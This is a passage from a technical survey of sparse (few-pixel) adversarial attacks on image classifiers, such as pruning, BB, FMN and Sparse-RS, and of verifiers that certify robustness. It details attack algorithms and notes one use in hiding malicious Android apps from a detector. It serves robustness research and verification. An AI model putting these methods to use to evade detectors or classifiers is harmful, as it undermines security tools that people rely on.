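The search ends with {d, e}, the minimum change. Forward greedy search missed it because d seems useless when tested while e still has its original value. Pruning tests d after e has been altered, so restoring d removes their whole joint effect of 3. Pruning also solves the Set Cover network with the flat margin. With A, B and C all chosen, restoring A or B leaves an element uncovered and undoes the flip, but restoring C has no effect.

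Pruning n features down to a small change takes about n²/2 runs of the classifier, or about 307,000 for a 784-pixel image and 4.7 million for an image with 3,072 colour values. Forward search takes only about n runs for each feature it adds, so it requires far fewer runs when the final change has few features.

Pointwise is a pruning attack that first causes a misclassification and then greedily restores pixels. In 2026, Song and colleagues compared it with SparseEvo, an evolutionary search over which pixels to alter, on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The attacks were limited to about 1,000 runs and had no access to scores or gradients. On one network, Pointwise altered 5.7% of the pixels and reduced the accuracy score from 0.798 to 0.433, while SparseEvo altered 5.4% and reduced it to 0.228. On another, the two did similar damage, but Pointwise altered 10.5% of the pixels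 and SparseEvo 5.3%. A thousand runs is far too few to test every pixel even once, so this comparison shows how pruning performs when it is stopped early.

### Features that hide each other

Pruning fails on a different kind of classifier. Take four features, f, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which start at 0 and can rise to 1, with

margin = 2.5 − max(3f, (31/30)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃))

Changing f alone gives a margin of −0.5, so the smallest change alters one feature. With all four features at 1, the two quantities inside the maximum are 3 and 3.1, and the margin is −0.6. Pruning restores f first, because that leaves the margin at −0.6, while restoring any of the others raises it to −0.5. After that, restoring x₁, x₂ or x₃ would raise the margin to about 0.43, so the search stops with three altered features. Forward greedy search would pick f in its first round and finish.

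Here f and the other three features are substitutes, because their joint effect is 3.1 but their separate effects add up to 6.1. Forward search underestimates the effect of complements because it tests each one without its partner, and backward search underestimates the effect of substitutes because it removes each one while a replacement is still in place.

Running both searches and keeping the smaller answer would solve both examples, but not every case. Suppose the term 3f becomes 3 × max(0, d + e − 1), so that the minimum change is {d, e}. Forward search again misses d and e. Backward search restores both without undoing the flip, because changing x₁, x₂ and x₃ is enough. Both searches return {x₁, x₂, x₃}.

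Large groups of complements can also make pruning miss the minimum. Suppose four features lower the margin by 3 if they all change and have no effect otherwise, while three other features lower it by 1 each. If the decision flips once the margin has fallen by 2.5, the three separate features are the minimum. Pruning restores those three first, because restoring each one raises the margin by only 1, and keeps the group of four.

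### Exchanging one feature for another

In the five-feature example, a search that has reached {a, b, c}, where the margin is −0.2, could try swapping an altered feature for an unaltered one. Replacing c with d or e raises the margin to 0.6, replacing b with either raises it to 0.7, and replacing a with either raises it to 0.8. All six swaps make the margin positive and so undo the flip, which means this search gets no closer to {d, e}.

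Exchanging two features at once works. Replacing b and c with d and e lowers the margin to −1.5, and pruning then restores a. But the number of possible exchanges grows quickly. With k altered features out of n, there are C(k, s) × C(n − k, s) ways to exchange s of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 10 altered pixels in a 784-pixel image, with one new value per pixel, the numbers are:

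| Pixels exchanged at once | Exchanges to test in one round | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,740 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 13.5 million | 13 seconds |
| 3 | 9.2 billion | 2.6 hours |

Attacks on real networks therefore avoid testing every restoration or exchange. Some use gradients to choose what to restore, and others try exchanges at random.

### Why the starting point matters

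Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built an early attack that prunes with gradients. It uses their L2 attack, which looks for a misclassified image close to the original in straight-line distance, and works in rounds:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by its gradient at the altered image, to estimate how much that pixel helped.
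3. Freeze the pixel that helped least at its original value.
4. Repeat from the last solution until the L2 attack fails, then return the last success.

When Carlini and Wagner replaced step 2 with freezing the pixel that had the smallest change, the final L0 count was 1.5 times as high. Rerunning the L2 attack also lets the remaining pixels change further to make up for a frozen one, which plain pruning doesn't allow.

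Carlini and Wagner describe the set of pixels their L0 attack finds as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", but a smaller subset of those pixels might also flip the classifier. The attack stops the first time its inner L2 attack fails to find an adversarial example, without checking whether it could have frozen a different pixel. The L2 attack is also a gradient search, so it can fail when a solution exists.

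On the five-feature example, the attack gets the wrong answer despite pruning. The L2 attack starts at the original input, where d and e have no slope, so it changes only a, b and c. Pruning then freezes d and e first because they contributed nothing. If the L2 attack started from a point where d + e was above 1, it could reach the closest flipped input, which has d and e at about 0.81 and the other three features below 0.3. Pruning would then freeze c, b and a, and return {d, e}.

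In tests on MNIST digits, each attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the better of two versions of JSMA, which adds pixels greedily, changed 45. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 2 to 10 times as long as their optimised version of JSMA. The two attacks also choose pixel values differently, so the difference in pixel counts isn't due only to one shrinking a set of pixels and the other growing one.

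Freezing a pixel is permanent, so an early mistake can't be corrected. In *AutoAdversary*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) delay the decision. They train a small network during the attack to give every colour value a weight between 0 and 1, and gradually push the weights towards 0 or 1. If they push too hard at the start, the weights settle before training has any effect, and the selection is no better than random.

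Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from a real image that the classifier puts in another class. Their attack, usually called BB, then moves along the decision boundary:

1. Use up to ten steps of binary search between that image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Compute the margin's gradient there, which gives a flat approximation of the boundary.
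3. Among the valid points on that flat surface and within a set distance of the current point, move to the one that differs from the original in the fewest features.
4. Repeat from step 2.

If BB starts on the five-feature example with every feature at 1, the binary search stops with each feature at about 0.63, where d + e is 1.26 and both d and e have a slope of −3. If step 3 allows a long enough move, BB then goes directly to (0, 0, 0, 0.92, 0.92), which changes only d and e, the minimum pair. If it starts from (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) instead, d and e have no slope and BB keeps {a, b, c}. Like pruning, BB also has trouble with substitutes. In the example with f, starting with all four features at 1 leads to {x₁, x₂, x₃}, because f has no slope at the boundary.

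Cinà and colleagues ran BB on the same networks with and without a misclassified image to start from. The version that starts from a misclassified image, which they call BBadv, succeeded on every image. The table gives the median number of colour values changed (pixels for MNIST), counting a failure as infinite.

| Network | Success without a supplied start | Median without | Median with |
|---|---|---|---|
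| MNIST, first network | 100% | 18 | 19 |
| MNIST, second network | 100% | 18 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | 14.7% | – | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 58.6% | 33 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 (2 networks) | 27.6–29.5% | – | 22–34 |

On CIFAR-10, BB often stopped early because it couldn't find a misclassified input by itself. Starting it from a real image of another class avoids this problem but can lead to larger changes. On the second MNIST network, BB always succeeded with or without a supplied image, but the changes were about five times as large with one.

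BBadv needs about 2,000 runs and gradient computations in total, the same as σ-zero, but it is much slower because of the calculation in step 3.

### Letting the budget move

FMN adjusts the budget as it goes, so it can both grow and shrink a change. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describe each iteration as follows:

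1. If the current input still gets its old decision, raise the budget. If the decision has flipped, lower it.
2. Take a gradient step of a set length to lower the margin.
3. Keep the largest changes up to the budget, restore every other feature, and clip the result to the valid range.

Until it first finds an input that flips the classifier, FMN uses the margin and gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and sets the budget from that estimate. Afterwards, it adjusts the budget by a small percentage that shrinks over time, so the search crosses the boundary back and forth in ever smaller steps.

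FMN can't find {d, e} from the original input, because its gradient steps never move those features, but it can if it starts with every feature at 1. From there, the gradient step moves d and e three times as far as a, making them the two largest changes. As the budget falls, FMN restores c, then b, then a. Pintor and colleagues ran FMN from both the original image and a misclassified one.

FMN is fast. In attacks that accepted any wrong class, it needed an average of 22 to 182 runs, depending on the network, to get within 10% of its final L0 result. On CIFAR-10, each run took a little over half as long as a BB run. But like PGD0, FMN keeps the largest changes, so it can still undo the progress made on a feature with a weak slope in every iteration.

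Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, only grow the change, but they do it gradually. A homotopy method solves a series of problems, each slightly different from the last, and starts each one from the previous solution. Here, the objective is a loss plus a penalty for each altered value, and the penalty falls from one problem to the next:

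1. Choose a penalty so high that altering anything is barely worthwhile.
2. Take gradient steps, keeping a change only if its gain exceeds a bar set by the penalty. The gain is the quantity that PGD0 uses to rank pixels.
3. Cap how many more values can change than at the start of the round.
4. If the average change is much smaller than the permitted size, treat the search as stuck. Tighten the cap, and push the values already altered further in the direction that reduces the loss.
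5. If the decision hasn't flipped, lower the penalty and repeat.

Zhu and colleagues tested these parts on attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, where each colour value could change by at most 5% of its range. The table gives the average number of values changed.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty, chosen by binary search | 283 | 13,582 |
| Falling penalty only | 223 | 16,343 |
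| Falling penalty with the cap and the push | 168 | 2,889 |

On ImageNet, gradually lowering the penalty gave worse results until Zhu and colleagues added the cap and the push. Without the cap, a small drop in the penalty can admit many values at once. The push helps when the search has found useful values but hasn't moved them far enough. It can't add new ones, so on the five-feature example the method would still add a, b and c and never change d or e.

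In the main test, the full method changed 165 values on CIFAR-10 and 2,706 on ImageNet, while GreedyFool changed 289 and 10,837. The full method was slower, taking 23 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 517 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 0.4 and 71 seconds for GreedyFool.

### Swapping at random

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, avoid gradients altogether. Their random search keeps the number of altered pixels fixed:

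1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every colour channel at its minimum or maximum.
2. Restore some of the altered pixels at random, and give the same number of unaltered pixels random extreme colours.
3. Run the classifier, and keep the exchange only if the margin has fallen.
4. Repeat from step 2, exchanging fewer pixels as the search goes on.

In their main ImageNet tests, the share of altered pixels exchanged falls from 15% to 1.5%, though at least one is always exchanged. Each iteration runs the classifier once. The method also suits features that are either on or off. In one test, Croce and colleagues used it to hide malicious Android apps from a detector by adding up to 80 or 160 features to an app's manifest.

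Random search can use features with no slope because it measures each swap's real effect. But it rejects any swap that doesn't lower the margin, so it can still get stuck. In the five-feature example with a budget of 2, it swaps one feature at a time. If it starts at {a, b}, every swap raises the margin. If it starts with d and one of a, b or c, it finds {d, e} only if it swaps in e before replacing d.

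If every altered feature is set to 1, the search starts at {d, e} with probability 1/10 and at a pair containing exactly one of d and e with probability 6/10. From any of the latter pairs, it reaches {d, e} one time in three. A single start therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × 1/3, or 30%, and at least one of ten independent starts succeeds about 97% of the time.

This success depends on the small number of features. If the other features all have separate effects, the chance of reaching a single hidden pair is always three times the chance of guessing it. With 784 features, the chance of reaching it is about one in 102,000 per start. Exchanging more pixels at once hardly helps. With a budget of 100 in an image of 50,176 pixels, the first exchanges bring in 15 new pixels, and the chance that they include a particular pair is about one in 12 million.

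Even without interactions, random search is better at finding a good set than the best one. For a linear classifier with n on/off features, Croce and colleagues prove that the expected number of runs needed to find k features that are all among the best m, exchanging one at a time, is

(n − k) × k × the sum of 1/((k − i)(m − i)) for i from 0 to k − 1

Random search is efficient when many sets of features work, but very inefficient when it must find the single best set. For example, a 224 by 224 image has n = 150,528 colour values. With k = 50, finding 50 features among the best 5,000 takes fewer than 9,000 runs on average. Finding exactly the best 50 takes about 12 million, although testing every feature separately and sorting them would take only about 150,000.

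In Croce and colleagues' tests, many sets of pixels worked. With a budget of 50 pixels on an ordinary ImageNet network, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 13.0% for PGD0 and 18.0% for CornerSearch. Sparse-RS used an average of 737 runs of the network per image, and half the images needed 88 or fewer, while CornerSearch used about 600,000.

The more recent comparison by Cinà and colleagues is less favourable to Sparse-RS. They allowed attacks to change 100 colour values on ImageNet, and gave Sparse-RS 2,000 runs and the gradient-based attacks 1,000 runs and 1,000 gradients. On an ordinary network, Sparse-RS succeeded on 89.3% of images, compared with 95.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 99.7% for σ-zero. On the most resistant network in the test, the figures were 45.9%, 66.3% and 78.8%. The 2,000-run limit probably held Sparse-RS back, because Zhong and Liu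 found that it was still improving at 10,000 iterations on CIFAR-10.

### What restarts can fix

These methods can end at different answers from different starts, so one remedy is to run them several times and keep the smallest change. To measure how much this helps, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starts, and kept the best result for each image. They then repeated the comparison using the same settings for all images. The table gives the median number of values changed when any wrong class counted as success.

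| Network | BB, best per image | FMN, best per image | BB, same settings | FMN, same settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 7 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ | 8 | 9 | 152 | 33 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 | 15 | 15 | 52 | 18 |
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness | 94 | 5 | 145 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ (2 networks) | 8–12 | 8–11 | 28–44 | 11–17 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 13 | 14 | 32 | 16 |

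With the best run for each image, the two attacks are nearly equal on every network but one. With the same settings for all images, BB's count on the MNIST network trained against L∞ is 19 times as high. A tester who used only one configuration could therefore greatly overestimate the minimum. An experiment by Brendel and colleagues separates the effect of new starts from that of new settings, which these figures don't. Using one setting instead of eight made their L2 and L∞ attacks about 4% worse. Cutting the repetitions from five to one as well made them 15% to 19% worse in total. They didn't report this test for L0.

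Restarts multiply the computation an attack uses, so a fair comparison has to count them. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues give every attack the same maximum number of runs and gradient computations, because earlier comparisons had often let one attack use more than another.

Repeating a search from a new start helps only if that start can lead to a different answer. On the five-feature example, FMN would return {a, b, c} from any start where d + e stays below 1. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail on the same networks. A different kind of search can therefore help more than repeating the same one.

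Croce and colleagues give the example of two MNIST classifiers that run 50 steps of gradient descent for every prediction, which makes the classifiers' gradients impractical to compute. The classifiers' designers had tested them using Pointwise with ten restarts and 12 changed pixels allowed, and found robust accuracies of 69% and 77%. Sparse-RS, with five restarts of 10,000 runs each, reduced those figures to 45% and 49%.

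## How close the methods come to the true minimum

Even Sparse-RS's lower figures for the two MNIST classifiers are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed changes that would flip the remaining images. Measuring how far an attack is from the minimum requires a certified lower bound.

### Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU network almost has this form already, because everything in it except the ReLUs is a weighted sum. Deng and colleagues use an encoding by Tjeng and colleagues that gives each ReLU a switch s, which must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between L and U, with L below zero and U above it, the output y must satisfy:

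- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ U × s
- y ≤ z − L × (1 − s)

Setting s to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal z. The only output that satisfies every constraint is max(0, z).

With an L0 budget, the solver must also choose which features to change. Each feature gets its own switch, which is 1 if the feature may change and 0 if it must keep its original value, and at most k switches may be 1. The three values of a colour pixel share one switch. The budget also makes the ReLU switches harder to fix in advance, because a pixel that can go from black to white may push a ReLU to either side of zero. If every pixel could move only slightly, many ReLUs couldn't cross zero, and the solver could fix their switches before searching.

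The solver uses a method called branch and bound. It first lets all the switches take fractional values, which leaves a linear program it can solve quickly. If the lowest margin in this relaxation is above zero, no change within the budget flips the decision. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional switch, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and 1 in another, and repeats the process on both.

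In the five-feature example, the last ReLU receives d + e − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. With a fractional switch, its output can be as high as (d + e)/2, so the lowest relaxed margin is

2.5 − a − 0.9b − 0.8c − 1.5d − 1.5e

With a budget of 1, the relaxed score can't fall below 1.0, so no single change flips the decision. With a budget of 2, it falls to −0.5 when d and e are both 1. All the switches are whole numbers in this solution, so it is a real change. Solving two linear programs is therefore enough to find the minimum and prove it. Features d and e have no slope at the starting point, but they have the largest weights in the relaxation because it covers the ReLU's whole range.

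Real networks have far more switches. Deng and colleagues gave this kind of program to Gurobi, a commercial solver, with budgets of 3 to 6 pixels. Gurobi proved 1,245 of 1,817 cases on small fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, but none on convolutional networks.

### Bounds that need only sorting

A faster method bounds each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. Combining these lines across the layers gives a weighted sum of the input features that never exceeds the margin. To find the lowest value this sum can reach when at most k features change, the method only has to sort the features by how much each can lower it and subtract the k largest amounts, as with a linear classifier. If the result is above zero, changing k or fewer features can't flip the decision.

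Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended this top-k calculation to colour images and to features with any range. They also worked out the convex hull of the permitted inputs, the smallest convex set that contains them. It consists of the inputs within range whose total movement is at most k, with each feature's movement measured as a fraction of the distance to the end of its range. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so the non-convex budget adds no error to these bounds. All the error comes from replacing the ReLUs with lines.

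That error can be large even when only one pixel may change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the bounds with exact results on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. On a fully connected MNIST network, the bounds proved robustness for 94 of the 97 robust images. On each of four convolutional MNIST networks, 93 to 95 images were robust, but the bounds proved this for only 0 to 57. On two networks for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and one for CIFAR-10, the bounds proved robustness for none of the 219 robust images.

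### Covering every set of pixels

The bounds are tighter when fewer pixels can change, because each ReLU's input then has a narrower range. A solver can therefore split the image into overlapping blocks of pixels and check one block at a time. If no change within a block flips the decision, then changing any subset of that block's pixels can't flip it either.

Every set of k pixels must be contained in at least one block. A collection of blocks that meets this condition is called a covering design. For example, if k = 2, pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs. The three blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six, so three checks can replace six.

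The number of checks falls quickly as blocks get larger. For changes of up to 5 pixels in a 784-pixel image, blocks of 50 pixels require at least 1.15 million checks, and blocks of 100 require at least 32,000. Real coverings need more because their blocks overlap. But larger blocks are more likely to fail the check, so the best size depends on the network and the image.

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented the first solver of this kind, Calzone, at the programming conference SPLASH in 2023. Calzone tests sample blocks of each size to see how often the bounds succeed and how long they take, then picks the sizes with the lowest expected total time. When a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks or, if it has exactly k pixels, settles it with a mixed-integer program. CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), starts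 from coverings whose blocks can differ in size.

Both solvers let every pixel in a block change at once, which is more than the budget permits. In the five-feature example with a budget of 2, the blocks {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, c, e} contain every pair except {d, e}. The ReLU stays off in both blocks because only one of d and e can change. But if a, b and c all change, the margin falls to −0.2, so the check fails. The top-k calculation allows only two changes, which leaves a margin of at least 0.6 and proves both blocks safe. The mixed-integer program then only has to examine {d, e}, where it finds the flip.

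Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that adding the top-k calculation to CoVerD made it 1.2 to 7.1 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. They still allowed five hours per image on eight graphics processors.

### Proofs that cover changes outside the block

Deng and colleagues' solver, FocusBranch, can allow some of the changed pixels to fall outside the block. Each check has a focus set and a level l, and it covers every change within the budget that alters at most k − l pixels outside the focus set. Setting l equal to k gives the blocks of the earlier solvers. Lowering l lets one small focus set cover many more changes.

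In the five-feature example with a budget of 2, FocusBranch could start with single features at level 1. The check on {a} covers every pair that includes a. It succeeds because the ReLU can't switch on, so the margin stays at 0.6 or more. The checks on {b} and {c} also succeed, but those on {d} and {e} fail because each allows the other feature to change as well. FocusBranch would then add a second feature to each failed set, skipping any pair that an earlier proof covers. That leaves only {d, e} for the mixed-integer program.

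FocusBranch samples checks at every level and chooses the starting level with the lowest estimated time. It often starts at a low level on fully connected networks but almost always at k on convolutional networks, because each convolutional filter covers only a few pixels. A single free change outside the focus set can then alter one of the few pixels that matter, which makes the bound much looser.

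Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons: ten for MNIST, two for Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They used 100 images per network, except for the largest network and the CIFAR-10 network, which they tested on ten images each and only with a budget of 3. They chose from images that were classified correctly and had no known flip within the budget. The time limit was 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network.

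| Budget in pixels | Candidates | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) | 2 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 10 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 99 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 279 |

With a budget of 5, CoVerD proved 100 of the same 740 candidates, or 375 with the top-k calculation added. Some of FocusBranch's lead comes from checking many sets at once on graphics processors, especially for convolutional networks. The mixed-integer program is now mostly a last resort, and 92.6% of FocusBranch's proofs never used it.

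The fall at 6 pixels is to be expected, because a 784-pixel image has about 130 times as many sets of six pixels as sets of five. Five of the networks had also been trained to resist L0 changes, using a method that makes proofs easier, so other networks of the same size may be harder to settle.

### What the proofs reveal about attacks

With both proofs and known flips, one can give a range for robust accuracy. The proved images set the lower end, and the images with no known flip set the upper end. These are the combined ranges for the 11 networks that Deng and colleagues tested on 100 images each:

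| Budget in pixels | Images with a known flip | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 209 | 76.3–77.2% |
| 5 | 318 | 58.3–67.3% |
| 6 | 412 | 33.4–58.7% |

Robust accuracy is known exactly at 3 pixels, and many of the known flips are proven to be minimum changes. For 91 images, the smallest known flip alters 4 pixels, and FocusBranch proved that 3 aren't enough. For another 109, the smallest known flip alters 5 pixels, and at least 99 of those flips are minimum changes because only ten images remained undecided at 4 pixels.

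σ-zero probably deserves much of the credit for this, but the published figures don't show how much. Deng and colleagues ran it on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks before attempting any proofs. If its flips had been the only ones used to remove images, σ-zero could have missed a flip on at most 0.2% of the remaining cases at 3 pixels and 1.2% at 4. However, they also removed images for which FocusBranch had found a flip at a smaller budget, or for which any earlier solver had found one. They don't count how many of those flips σ-zero had missed. The undecided cases therefore limit only what all the methods together could have missed.

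For the CIFAR-10 network, Deng and colleagues took the known flips from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's results because σ-zero doesn't count whole pixels. That network therefore provides no evidence about σ-zero. Without it, only one of 949 candidates is undecided at 3 pixels.

A certified lower bound also depends on correct software. Deng and colleagues left a library called auto_LiRPA out of their comparison because it had certified some images that other tools could flip. The mathematics was sound, but the code assumed that every input value lay between 0 and 1, and some of the networks take rescaled inputs outside that range. A claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed flip, which takes only one run of the classifier, so it is worth running attacks even on certified images.

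### Whether the number of classes sets a limit

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that changing about as many features as there are classes should be enough to move any input into any chosen class. If this were right, it would give an upper bound for networks of any size without a search. For m classes, the argument goes like this:

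1. Draw a straight line from the original input to any input in the chosen class, and record the network's m scores along it.
2. Return to the original input and freeze all but m of its features.
3. While no ReLU switches, the network is linear, so m equations relate the m free features to the m scores. Solve them to find how the features must move for the scores to follow the recorded path.
4. When a ReLU switches, solve the new equations and continue to the end of the path.

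The free features may move many times, but the L0 count never exceeds m. However, the step given by the new equations may lead straight back across the boundary where the ReLU switched. Freeing one extra feature lets the search avoid this, but raises the limit to m + 1. Shamir and colleagues don't rule out a path on which the steps keep shrinking and the search never reaches the end.

In a test on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units, changing the same 11 pixels by different amounts turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits. This matches the prediction of m + 1 pixels for m classes, since MNIST has ten. The algorithm found no solution with ten pixels, but that doesn't prove that 11 were necessary.

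In the argument, features can take any value, which greatly affects the L0 count. In the five-feature example, raising a alone to 2.6 would flip the decision. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images, and suggest that keeping pixels within range may require changing more of them.

The argument also requires its equations to have a solution. Shamir and colleagues consider this almost certain, because a random matrix is almost never singular. But ReLUs can leave whole regions where a feature has no effect, as with d and e at the start of the five-feature example. A Set Cover network with 100 non-overlapping sets has only two classes, yet flipping its output requires changing all 100 inputs, even if they can take any value. So the number of classes can't limit the minimum change for every ReLU network, although it may be a fair guide for some trained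 ones.

Even where the guide applies, it can greatly overestimate the number of changes needed. It gives about 1,001 changes for an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, but σ-zero's median was between 3 and 23 colour values on the networks tested. Shamir and colleagues reproduce every score of an input from a chosen class, whereas flipping a decision only requires another class's score to exceed that of the current class.

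### Networks too large for proofs

For ImageNet-sized networks, only upper bounds on the minimum are known. A 224 by 224 image has about 2.6 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, roughly a billion times as many as an MNIST digit. The bounds used to rule out sets are also looser for larger and deeper networks, so more sets would need an exact check. FocusBranch relied heavily on mixed-integer programming for the network with 34,688 neurons, even at a budget of 3.

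Results on small networks are a poor guide to larger ones, both because the networks differ in size and because proofs are available mainly where the minimum is 6 pixels or fewer. On the two MNIST networks in σ-zero's own tests, the attack changed a median of 9 pixels on one and 16 on the other. With 16 pixels, a search has more chances to miss complements and to reach irreducible changes that it can't shrink. Near-perfect results at 4 pixels therefore don't show that attacks come close to the minimum when they change 16.

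The best upper bounds also keep falling, as they did when σ-zero overtook FMN. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues give attacks equal computation and score each one by how close it comes to the optimal solution. When the minimum is unknown, the best result from any attack has to stand in for it, so an attack's score can fall because someone invents a better attack. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs in the code of many attacks that kept the attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. Some published differences between attacks may therefore come from programming errors.

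Two networks can have similar robust accuracy under attack even though the true value is known much more precisely for one than for the other. With a budget of 6 pixels, two of Deng and colleagues' MNIST networks have robust accuracies of 60% and 62% when only known flips are counted. FocusBranch proved 29 images robust on the first network and 55 on the second, so the true figure is between 29% and 60% for the first and between 55% and 62% for the second. For an ImageNet network, testers have only the upper figure, so a reported robust accuracy of 60% means "at most 60%", and a new attack could change how two such networks rank.
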